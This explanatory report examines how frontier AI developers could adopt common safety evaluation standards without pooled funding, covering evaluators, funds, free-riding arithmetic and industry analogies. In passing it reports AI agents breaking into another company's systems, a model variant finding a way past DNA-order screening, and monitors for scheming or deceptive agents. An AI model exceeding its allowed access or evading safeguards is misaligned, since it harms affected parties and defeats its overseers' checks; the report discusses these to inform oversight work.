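# Getting frontier AI developers to adopt common safety evaluation standards without pooled funding

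## Who evaluates frontier models and who pays for it

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, are companies that build AI models at or near the highest level of general capability. Before releasing a model, they run safety evaluations, which are tests of whether the model can cause serious harm, whether it tends to, or whether its safeguards hold. In most evaluations, testers give the model questions or a staged task and study its responses. The developer then summarises the results in a system card, a document published with the model that describes its tests and safeguards. The developer's response to a worrying result depends on its safety framework, a published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a danger threshold.

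Many developers also bring in third-party evaluators, organisations that test models or audit safety practices and are neither the developer nor its owner. Two that appear often are the nonprofits METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which studies whether developers could lose control of their most advanced AI agents, and SecureBio, which measures whether models could help someone cause a biological catastrophe. Outside evaluators bring specialist knowledge and think of tests that the company's own staff would not. But each evaluator negotiates its own terms. Evaluators told NPR for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that no standards govern how they work with the companies or what goes into their reports. A common evaluation standard would set out what to test, when and how to test it, and how to report the results, so that readers could compare results across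 companies.

### One evaluation, from test to release

One example is GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model of summer 2026. OpenAI's safety framework rates a model "High" risk in biology if it can meaningfully help novices create known severe threats. OpenAI hypothesizes that a lack of laboratory skill holds most novices back, especially the unwritten knowledge of why an experiment has gone wrong, so it tests for that knowledge.

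OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists four tests for the High threshold, one of which is a set of 350 virology questions from SecureBio. Each question describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. The model earns credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. SecureBio recruited 36 virology experts to take the test. Their mean score was 22.1%, and the expert at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%. OpenAI rounded that up to 31%, treated it as the score of a very good expert, and made it the warning line. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.5%.

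OpenAI did not base its rating on that score alone. On a second test, about repairing published lab protocols, Sol scored 43.5%, below the threshold of 54%. Across the GPT-5.6 family, scores exceeded the thresholds on three of the four tests, though OpenAI thought that two of them might have become too easy to tell strong models apart. It rated the models High as a precaution. None passed any of the three tests for the next level, "Critical". The High rating required OpenAI to add safeguards, including classifiers that check Sol's output as it is generated and can stop a dangerous answer partway.

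SecureBio chose its own tests. OpenAI switched off its biological content filters for them and supplied a "railfree" variant, a version that has not learned to refuse requests. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that the model beat every human expert on all four knowledge tests. The railfree variant also found a known but impractical way to get past a commercial tool that screens orders for synthetic DNA, a task that the version meant for launch refused.

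On 26 June 2026 OpenAI released Sol to a small group of trusted organisations. OpenAI said the US government had asked it to start with this limited release before a broader one. After these first customers had access, SecureBio tested the released model's safeguards. In the least favourable result, Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse over 90%.

OpenAI chose the warning lines, interpreted the scores and decided whether to release the model. METR (2026) evaluated the same model under a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI's communications and legal staff to approve the published text. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but it noted that OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

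### Four sources of money

The developer is the most obvious payer. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers every outside assessor compensation, either in cash or in free use of its models. Some assessors decline, and payment never depends on the result. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly to place evaluators inside the company, but CNBC (2026) quotes its view that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources".

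METR is funded by philanthropy. It takes no payment from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses large amounts of free model access. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million for the whole of 2024, according to CNBC. By contrast, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage founded to promote independent audits, has accepted donations from staff at leading AI companies. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, the institute had raised $7.5 million at launch and wanted $13 million, enough for 14 staff.

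Governments fund their own testing institutes at very different levels. The US centre, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives $10 million a year. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts that at about one-eighth of the annual budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that in October 2026 the British government promised the institute a further £120 million. According to CEPA, a policy research institute, the British testers found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and all were fixed before launch.

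The fourth source is a shared fund, known in the field as pooled funding. Several developers, called contributors, pay into the fund, and someone else spends the money on evaluation.

### The AI Safety Fund

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, announced a pooled fund, the AI Safety Fund, on 25 October 2023. The joint announcement, OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023), put the initial commitments at over $10 million. That total includes gifts from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the investor Jaan Tallinn, so the four companies committed only part of it.

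The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, first ran the fund. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and since then the Frontier Model Forum has managed the money directly, as its *AI Safety Fund* records. The Forum is the contributors' own trade body, so there is less separation between those who pay into the fund and those who spend it than there was at the start, though nothing suggests that the Forum has steered a grant towards a friendly researcher.

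The fund has made two rounds of grants. The first, announced in Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* (April 2024), was limited to research on deployed versions of models, which excluded the testing that matters most to a release decision. The last open call closed in January 2025. In December 2025, Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals. Together they had received more than $5 million, an average of a little under $500,000 each. SecureBio received a grant to evaluate whether AI agents can carry out tasks that enable large-scale harm. Apollo Research, another evaluator, received one to build monitors that look for scheming by AI agents, and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign received one to assess the cybersecurity risks of agents that operate computers. Other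 grants funded less closely related work, such as a University of Toronto project on how sanctions work among groups of language models.

These research grants improve evaluation tools, but they do not pay for anyone to examine a particular company's next model before launch. The Forum says it will spend the remaining money on narrowly scoped research projects. Unless it has received new donations, probably less than half of the original sum remains.

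OpenAI has also contributed to a related fund, the Alignment Project, which the British institute created to support research on making AI systems behave as intended. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* puts the fund's total at more than £27 million. OpenAI said that its money would not influence which projects were chosen. The Alignment Project does not pay for evaluations of companies either, but it is an example of a developer giving money and letting a public body decide how to allocate it.

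### The proposal for an AI Assessment Fund

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a fund that would pay for evaluations of companies. Each leading company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on developing general-purpose AI (models that can do many kinds of task), and philanthropists could add to it. The fund, not the company being evaluated, would choose and pay the assessor. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society, set the qualifications for assessors and approve a list of methods. The Forum would start the fund by convening its founding members and providing the first money.

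Koivula and Tlaie argue that many assessors are small, and a small organisation that depends on one company's contracts has a reason to go easy on that company, even if nobody asks it to. They point to Enron, the energy company that collapsed in the early 2000s. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was earning millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud. They also cite research on financial auditing in which such incentives bias findings towards what management wants to hear. A roughly similar arrangement already exists in AI. NPR found that Accenture, whose staff are to assess Anthropic from the inside, also works with another part of Anthropic to promote its products to businesses. The proposal would remove this kind of tie, which is not itself evidence that the assessment is biased.

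The argument seems right about payment but is weaker on everything else that an evaluator needs from a developer. METR takes no company money, but NPR reports that it has disclosed an incentive to stay on cordial terms with developers, because it works with their unreleased models and receives free computing. SecureBio's test of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship, is a clearer example. OpenAI agreed to five business days and SecureBio got four, although several evaluators have adopted minimum conditions that describe at least 20 as often necessary. Even if a fund had paid for 20 days, OpenAI would still have had to grant them. Koivula and Tlaie see part of this problem, since they also ask for sufficient access, rotation of assessors who work with a single company, and a protected channel for reporting interference, none of which follows from pooling the money.

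For the administrator, they cite the Meridian Institute's management of the AI Safety Fund as a precedent for independent control, and suggest that it could ease antitrust worries about competitors pooling resources. This precedent is also awkward, because Meridian had announced its closure the month before they published.

### How much 0.05% would raise

Koivula and Tlaie estimated $10 million to $50 million per company, on capital spending that then ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion. Spending has since outgrown that range. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, reported the plans of those four companies after their first-quarter results. Applied to the whole sum, the rate gives

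$725 billion × 0.0005 = $362.5 million a year,

or about $91 million per company if the four spent equally.

This is an upper bound on what the four companies would owe. The $725 billion covers all their capital spending, including Amazon's warehouses and data centres that serve ordinary cloud customers, while the levy would apply only to the part spent on developing general-purpose AI. An outsider can hardly tell how large that part is, and each company would have a reason to define it narrowly. The sum excludes OpenAI and Anthropic. They rent much of their computing, and a levy on capital spending falls mainly on whoever builds the data centre, so a real fund would probably have to base their contributions on something else.

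| Money | Amount | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% of the four companies' planned spending | up to $362.5 million | One year (2026) |
| UK AI Security Institute | about $80 million | One year, worked out from the ratio in Associated Press, before the new £120 million |
| METR | about $71 million | Commitments raised over six months, per METR |
| US government centre | $10 million | One year, per Associated Press |
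| AI Safety Fund | over $10 million | Initial commitments, per OpenAI |

The levy's upper bound is about five times METR's commitments, four and a half times the British budget and 36 times the American one. The comparison with METR is rough, because donors may pay out their commitments over several years. Even if only a fifth of the $725 billion counted as general-purpose AI development, the levy would still raise $72.5 million a year.

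### Taking part without paying

A company that refuses to pay into a fund can still submit to the standard that the fund's evaluators use, through reporting, outside review or monitoring. Reporting means giving evaluation methods, results or incidents to the public or an authority in a set format. In an outside review, people who do not work for the developer check its models or claims at a given time. In monitoring, outsiders continuously observe the developer's models and practices.

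In all three, a non-contributor may be the company being examined. Meta, for instance, was not among the companies that started the AI Safety Fund, but METR studied the most capable internal models at Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for the first Frontier Risk Report, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). A non-contributor may also provide labour instead of cash. It can write up its own tests in the common form, lend specialists to review another developer's claims, or supply observers for longer-term monitoring. Its specialists would then be looking into a competitor's systems.

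## Whether a common standard needs every developer to pay

A company that stays out of a shared fund may still benefit from what the fund buys, and the companies that do pay may then see less reason to contribute. Economists call this free riding, and it is the main argument for making every developer contribute. How much free riding would harm a common evaluation standard depends on what the company refuses to do. Paying for a standard, adopting it and being checked against it are separate acts, and frontier developers already do some of them without the others.

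### Paying, adopting and being checked

Payment covers the cost of writing a standard and keeping it current, which includes hiring specialists to design the tests, doing trial runs, and replacing questions that have become too easy for newer models. A developer adopts the standard by running the tests at the agreed times and reporting the results in the agreed form. Outsiders then check whether it did so and whether its results hold up.

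OpenAI gave money to the Alignment Project without undergoing a safety check. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to allow government safety checks* (2026), those three companies agreed in May 2026 to share unreleased models with the US Commerce Department's testing centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They did not pay into a fund for the testing.

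Meta has agreed to a check that needs no shared fund either. It signed the Trump administration's AI accord, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, along with Google, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026. The accord does not yet give them a common standard, so the audits will be hard to compare if each company chooses its own auditor and criteria.

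Some standards work already separates writing a standard from checking conformity with it. Appia, an effort that OpenAI supports, will turn international standards into practical assessment criteria and publish them as open specifications. Third parties will then check whether a model or product conforms, according to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*. A company could use such a specification without having helped pay for its development.

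### The argument for compulsory contribution

The general form of the argument comes from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people with a common interest will often fail to act on it, because each can leave the work to the rest. Applied to evaluation, it runs as follows:

1. Evaluation to a common standard benefits every frontier developer.
2. A developer that does not pay gets the benefit anyway.
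3. Developers that can have the benefit for nothing will not pay, so contributors will leave the fund.
4. Therefore the standard will fail unless every developer has to contribute.

**Does every developer benefit?** Companies in a dangerous industry share a reputation. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) found that an accident at one US chemical company lowered the share prices of others, and that this damage shrank after the industry set up a self-regulation programme. Something similar seems to happen in AI. When OpenAI's agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the incident also added to the pressure on Google and Anthropic to agree on common rules.

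A standard would also help with the supply of evaluators. *An International Consortium for AI Risk Evaluations* (2023) proposes a consortium of AI developers and third-party evaluators to address three coordination problems: too little diversity among evaluators, badly allocated effort, and races to the bottom. A race to the bottom could start if developers favoured whichever evaluator asked the least of them. Evaluators and every careful developer would gain from preventing this, which is a reason to include evaluators alongside developers.

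But comparable results also make some developers look bad. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, fell well behind the best models in SecureBio's test of refusals. A company that compares badly might refuse to take part to avoid the publicity rather than to save money, and a compulsory fee would not remove that motive.

A developer that doesn't pay can still use the text of a common standard. Any number of companies can use it at no extra cost to those who wrote it, and each additional user makes it more valuable because readers can compare more models. When an outsider adopts the standard, the contributors miss out on the fee it might have paid but gain another comparable set of results.

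A company that has not paid can use the rulebook for free, but it can get expert testing only if someone agrees to provide it. Evaluators' time is limited. While SecureBio's staff were testing GPT-6 Astra, they could not test another company's model. A fund can also withhold this time from companies that have not paid. Secret test questions fall somewhere between the rulebook and evaluators' time, since testers can reuse them on many models, but every use adds some risk that the questions will leak into training data and lose their value.

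A contributor that could save money by leaving would still have to consider whether the standard would survive without it. Olson made an exception for small groups, in which one member may value the common good enough to pay for much of it alone. He also described "selective incentives", which are benefits that only contributors receive. There are few frontier developers, and a standards body could offer them several such incentives, such as a vote on what the tests contain.

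### What a fourth developer saves by not paying

Suppose three developers write a standard together. The figures here are invented for illustration and do not estimate real costs. Writing and updating the standard costs F = $30 million a year, split equally among k = 3 contributors. Each developer that adopts the standard also spends v = $5 million a year on testing its own models. A contributor's total cost is

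F/k + v = $30 million/3 + $5 million = $15 million a year.

If a fourth developer joined the fund, the cost of writing the standard would be split four ways, and each company would pay $7.5 million for writing plus $5 million for testing, or $12.5 million in all. If the fourth developer adopts the standard without contributing, it pays only the $5 million for testing. It saves $7.5 million a year, and each of the other three pays $2.5 million more than if the fourth had joined.

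| Contributors | Share of the writing cost | Contributor's total with testing | Cost to a company that adopts without paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $7.5 million | $12.5 million | n/a (all four pay) |
| 3 | $10 million | $15 million | $5 million |
| 2 | $15 million | $20 million | $5 million |
| 1 | $30 million | $35 million | $5 million |

The fourth developer's decision depends on b, the value it gets from meeting the standard, for example through customers who ask for it or lower legal risk. If the standard is free to use, the developer adopts it whenever b is above $5 million, but if the contributors require payment first, it adopts only when b is above $12.5 million. Between those two values, requiring payment stops the developer from adopting the standard and raises no money, so the case for letting non-contributors use it is strongest there.

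The $5 million is also an overestimate for a company that already tests its models. If the fourth developer spends $4 million a year on similar tests and can replace them with the common ones, adoption costs it only another $1 million.

A contributor that thinks of leaving has a harder sum to do. Suppose that it values meeting the standard at b, that contributors alone enjoy extra benefits worth s, and that the standard would survive its departure with probability p. If it stays, it gains b + s and pays $15 million. If it leaves and the standard survives, it can adopt for $5 million like any other outsider. If the standard collapses, it gets nothing and pays nothing. In millions of dollars, it stays when

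b + s − 15 > p(b − 5).

With b = 20 and no extra benefits, the left side is 5 and the right side is 15p, so the company stays only if the chance that the standard survives without it is below one in three. With extra benefits worth $4 million, it stays if that chance is below 60%. Once the extra benefits exceed $10 million, its full share of the writing cost, it stays even if the standard would certainly survive without it.

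Under this formula, members have more reason to stay in a fund that could collapse if one of them left than in a sturdier one. If one of the three leaves, the other two each pay $20 million and, at b = 20, just break even. If another then leaves, the last would face a bill of $35 million. A company that foresees this has a reason not to leave first, although it may also threaten to leave to get its way over the tests.

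The example supports the worry that contributors will leave, but only when a contributor expects the others to keep paying and gets little for its money that outsiders cannot also get.

It also assumes that each company pays for its own testing. If the three contributors instead paid for all four developers' tests, the total would be $30 million + 4 × $5 million = $50 million, or about $16.7 million per contributor. The fourth developer would then be using up evaluators' time at the contributors' expense, which is free riding in the full sense. One remedy is to charge it for its own evaluation and let it read the standard for free. To avoid the conflict of interest that Koivula and Tlaie worry about, it could pay an intermediary that picks the evaluator.

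Real developers are probably not staying out to save $7.5 million, which is about 0.004% of the average capital spending that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned for 2026. If a company of that size refuses to contribute, it more likely objects to the tests, to the access that testers want, or to the competitors in charge. For smaller developers, though, the $5 million for testing could be just as big an obstacle as the fee.

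### Brokers: membership and fees by law

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is the example most people in the AI debate use. It writes and enforces rules for US brokerage firms, licenses their employees, monitors the markets for manipulation and resolves disputes. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes it as a private nonprofit funded by member fees. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it.

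Federal law ties payment, adoption and checking together at FINRA. With narrow exceptions, a firm must join FINRA to deal in securities with the US public. Members must pay fees, follow the rules and admit examiners, so a broker cannot stay in the business and leave others to fund FINRA.

FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, began in 1939 as a voluntary body. It offered the kind of selective incentive Olson described, letting members give each other trade discounts that they had to deny to outsiders. Many firms joined, but some did not, and in 1964 Congress gave the SEC power to regulate the non-members directly. For almost twenty years after that, a broker could stay out of the association but still face rules and inspections. Congress ended that option in 1983, partly to spare the SEC the expense of running a second inspection programme.

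This history seems more useful for AI than FINRA's present form. It shows that a regulator can hold non-members to comparable rules for a long time without making them join, if it has the staff and legal power to inspect them. The arrangement ended partly because it duplicated work, which would become a problem sooner for the US government's small AI testing centre than it did for the SEC.

Compulsory membership, and the guaranteed income it gave FINRA, also did not keep offenders out of the industry. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) used FINRA's public records to follow US financial advisers from 2005 to 2015 and found that 7% had a record of misconduct. About half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year. The study doesn't show how advisers would have behaved without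 FINRA, so it doesn't prove that FINRA failed, and the research was possible only because FINRA makes firms disclose these records.

### Nuclear operators: inspection by peers

US nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Its members fund it through dues. Roughly every two years, a team from the institute, including staff borrowed from other utilities, inspects each plant and grades it. The institute does not publish the grades. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how the institute's president showed them to the assembled chief executives once a year, with every utility named.

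No statute requires operators to join, but all of them did. The main reason, as Rees's title indicates, was that after Three Mile Island the utilities believed another serious accident anywhere could close plants everywhere, so each had a strong interest in how well the country's worst plant was run. They also had a financial reason, because the industry's mutual insurer considered membership and inspection grades when providing cover. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that can shut a plant down, reinforced both reasons.

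The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much the institute depended on the Commission. The institute's inspectors criticised the plant's management repeatedly during the 1980s, and the owner, Philadelphia Electric, did little about it. In March 1987 the Commission ordered the plant to shut after learning that control-room operators had been asleep on duty. The institute then wrote a damning letter to the company's board. This time its criticism carried great weight, and the company's top executives left soon afterwards.

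Frontier developers could copy the institute's method by lending specialists to inspection teams, but competition makes this harder for them than it was for nuclear utilities. The utilities mostly sold electricity in separate territories, so they lost little by opening their plants to one another. *Deep Water* (2011), the national commission's report on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, recommended a similar safety institute for offshore drilling but warned that companies' fear of exposing proprietary information to competitors could make peer review harder. This warning applies even more strongly to frontier developers because they compete for the same customers and staff.

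### Chemical companies: dues without sanctions

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is the closest example of a voluntary standard that a trade body runs for its own members. The Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted it in the United States in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Every member had to sign up to principles and to codes on matters such as pollution prevention and process safety. In the early years, however, members reported on their own progress, no outsider had to verify the reports, and the association did not expel companies that fell behind.

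King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, asked whether members reduced their pollution faster than other chemical companies. They took data on toxic releases from a federal register for 1987 to 1996, weighted the chemicals by toxicity, and calculated whether each plant released more or less than others of its size and type. They then compared how members and non-members changed over time.

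Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and in some comparisons they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because poor performers can benefit from a good reputation that others have earned.

That conclusion has an obvious weakness, since companies chose whether to join, and the dirtier ones may have had a harder job ahead of them. Later work has tried to deal with this:

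- Lenox and Nash (2003), in *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection*, compared four trade-association programmes. The forestry programme, which did expel members for non-compliance, attracted cleaner companies than its industry's average, whereas Responsible Care attracted dirtier ones.
- Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, corrected statistically for companies' choice to join and used data up to 2001. They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to comparable plants.
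- The same two economists, in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), found that membership cut the likelihood of accidents by about 69%.

The accident result counts in the programme's favour and complicates the common view that Responsible Care was only for show. One possible explanation is that an accident is sudden, public and expensive for the company, while ordinary emissions are easier to overlook. If so, a voluntary AI standard might work better against dramatic failures, such as an agent breaking into another company's systems, than against a gradual loosening of safeguards, though this is a guess based on another industry. All this evidence also predates the association's requirement of third-party certification, so we can infer little from it about how the programme performed after outsiders began to check members.

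Responsible Care's members paid their dues and formally adopted its codes, but the programme lacked two things that FINRA and the nuclear institute had. Their inspectors could find out what a company was actually doing, and each body was backed by a government agency with the power to close the business. This pattern is suggestive at best, because it comes from only three industries that differ in many other ways, but it points towards making inspections and penalties compulsory before fees.

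### Hassabis's proposal

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, a plan for an American standards body modelled on FINRA. It suggests that the body should choose a set of benchmarks and treat any model above certain scores as "Frontier-class". Developers would at first share such models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, for tests of cyber and biological risk and of whether AI agents deceive people or get around their safeguards. Once the tests had been shown to work, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the US market.

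The body would start with tests developed in consultation with the companies and later build its own secret tests, so that developers could not train their models to pass them. It would update the tests perhaps every quarter. Models below the frontier, such as those from most startups and universities, would be exempt. Open models (which anyone can download) and foreign models would face the same tests as other frontier models.

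Hassabis writes only that funding would have to be substantial and would "likely mostly come from industry". He would eventually make passing the assessment compulsory, but he does not propose that every frontier developer must pay, so a developer could in principle refuse to contribute and still have to meet the standard. FINRA does not allow this, and anyone who drafts rules from his essay will have to decide whether to allow it.

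ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* asks why AI companies outside the United States would submit to American approval, and notes that access to the US market is the only motive Hassabis offers. That motive is very strong for a company with many American customers, and in the worked example it would raise b far above any plausible fee. It would have little effect on a developer that earns its money elsewhere or gives its model away for download.

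The plan quickly won support. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, among the plan's supporters, and Peers' *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support* adds OpenAI's Sam Altman. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei favours a tougher option, a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block releases from its first day.

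Hassabis told Axios that he hoped to have the body running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Three days after the essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-style proposal developed with the involvement of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

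### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The government plan stalled, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google went ahead without it. They had been discussing a standards body before Amodei publicly called for coordination on 12 September 2026, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the joint work three days later. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies intended to set up the body without government oversight and launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

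Li Jia (李佳) gives more background in a Chinese-language account of that reporting, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The White House had drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, but Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed the idea, and the order did not go ahead. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, attributes the order's failure to a lack of support inside the administration, which is compatible with Li's account.

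As Li describes the plan, the authority would have four jobs:

- support third-party testing of models before release;
- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- spell out how companies should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made;
- accredit independent auditors.

The working group had not decided whether the authority should also test models itself. Some members thought CAISI had too few resources for increasingly complex tests and wanted to add to those resources, but nobody had settled how the authority and CAISI would divide the work. Stan adds that the companies have not set out any enforcement powers. Judging by Responsible Care, this is the most worrying gap in the plan.

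Neither Li nor Stan reports who would pay. The founding companies presumably would, at least at first, since the government is not involved and Hassabis expected industry to provide most of the money. If so, the authority would start out roughly like the worked example, with three contributors and a rulebook that others could use.

#### Who falls outside

People familiar with the plan expected the first round of assessments to leave out Meta and many developers of open models. Li connects this with the vague definition of a frontier model. The authority would set the benchmarks that determine which developers' models need assessment, and its standards would apply to an excluded developer whose models reached the threshold. The founders had not decided how membership would work.

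Meta's omission is a little odd on technical grounds, because METR has already studied the company's models alongside those of the three founders. Zuckerberg's opposition to a new regulator may partly explain this, though Li does not say so. If the authority publishes its tests and Meta wants to use them, Meta has the resources to adopt them on its own, and the auditor it has agreed to hire under the White House accord could assess it against them. That would bring Meta under the common standard without paying its competitors' organisation.

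#### The fear of a barrier to entry

Some people in the industry worry that the authority will keep out competitors, especially developers of open models, who may have no say in the standards. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the largest American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), he accepts that AI needs guardrails but disputes who writes them, who may take part and whose interests they protect. His accusation also has some basis in antitrust law.

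Gomez raises a valid concern that a lower fee would not resolve. Even a free standard is a bad deal for a company if its competitors can write the tests around their own strengths, or set the threshold so that a newcomer faces an expensive assessment just as it begins to catch up. Hassabis's essay proposes a partial remedy, which is to exempt models below the frontier and give independent experts and open-source representatives seats on the board. It is unknown whether the three founders will keep those seats. Contributors also have a reason to resist sharing control, because a vote on the tests is one of the few benefits they can withhold from outsiders. In the worked example, that vote helps keep them in the fund. A standards body that wants outsiders to adopt its rules will probably have to share some of that influence and keep its contributors through other benefits, such as earlier access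 to evaluators.

Some people also doubt that a new body would change much. Li quotes a person involved in the Frontier Model Forum's work, who thinks that companies and policymakers sometimes create organisations to answer public concern without solving the problem. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, makes a more specific criticism in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Outside testers can find faults before release, but she argues that companies will not change their behaviour unless they must also fix those faults and someone passes failed results on to the outsiders they concern.

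The authority does not appear to have launched. One news aggregator reported a formal launch, but the companies had not confirmed it by early October 2026, and the accounts from late September describe a working group still considering candidates for chief executive.

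## Reporting evaluations and incidents in a common form

Reporting requires less from a developer that doesn't contribute funding than outside review or monitoring does, because it needs no shared money and no outsider has to enter the company's offices or use the model before release. Most frontier developers already publish system cards, so they would mainly need staff time to add the details those cards leave out.

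Those details matter because the same model can get very different scores on the same test.

### What a report has to state

Before readers can compare two companies' results, both reports have to state:

- which version of the model the company tested, since an early snapshot may be less capable than the version it releases;
- whether the safeguards were on, because a model that refuses a question may still know the answer;
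- how much effort testers put into drawing out the model's full ability (elicitation, in the field's jargon), including prompts, tools and computing time;
- how many attempts the model had at each question, and how the testers combined them;
- how well people did on the same test, and who those people were;
- what score the company would have treated as dangerous, and whether it chose that score before seeing the results.

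Suppose a developer gives a model 100 questions about laboratory work. With its safeguards off, the model always solves 30 of them, solves another 40 half the time, and never solves the last 30. Human experts average 60%, and the developer uses that as its warning line. If the model gets one attempt at each question, its expected score is

30 + 40 × 0.5 = 50%.

If it gets five independent attempts, and testers count a question as solved when any of the five is right, the score rises to

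30 + 40 × (1 − 0.5⁵) = 68.75%.

Now suppose testers leave the safeguards on and allow one attempt. The model refuses three questions in ten, spread evenly across the test, and scores 50 × 0.7 = 35%.

One company could truthfully report that its model scored 35%, far below the experts, and another with an identical model could truthfully report 69%, well above them. A reader who saw only those figures would think the second model much more dangerous. If both companies stated their test conditions, the reader would see that the results are compatible and that the safeguards lower the single-attempt score by 15 points, which anyone who got around the safeguards would regain.

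The right figure depends on the purpose. The 35% is close to what an ordinary user of the released product would get. The 69% is more relevant to someone who can test each answer in a laboratory and start again if it fails, but it overstates the help to a novice who cannot pick the right answer out of five. A common standard could reasonably require developers to report both.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested its o3 model on SecureBio's virology questions in spring 2025, using a format with one correct option per question. o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59%, which suggested no progress. When SecureBio later tested both models in its recommended all-or-nothing format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI's format may have been too easy to distinguish the two models. Its system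 card named the format, but readers would have needed to know about the harder one to see why the choice mattered.

Gaps of this sort are very common. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) sorted about 100,000 published results from 30 organisations by model, benchmark and metric. In 96.5% of the resulting combinations, the published record lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test. Where developers and outsiders had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers supplied none of these settings and the outsiders supplied 16.6% of them. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. These figures cover AI benchmarks in general, not only safety tests, and some of the differences will be due to chance, which the 5% cut-off does not account for. They still suggest that readers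 should not assume two published scores are comparable just because the tests share a name.

### The STREAM standard

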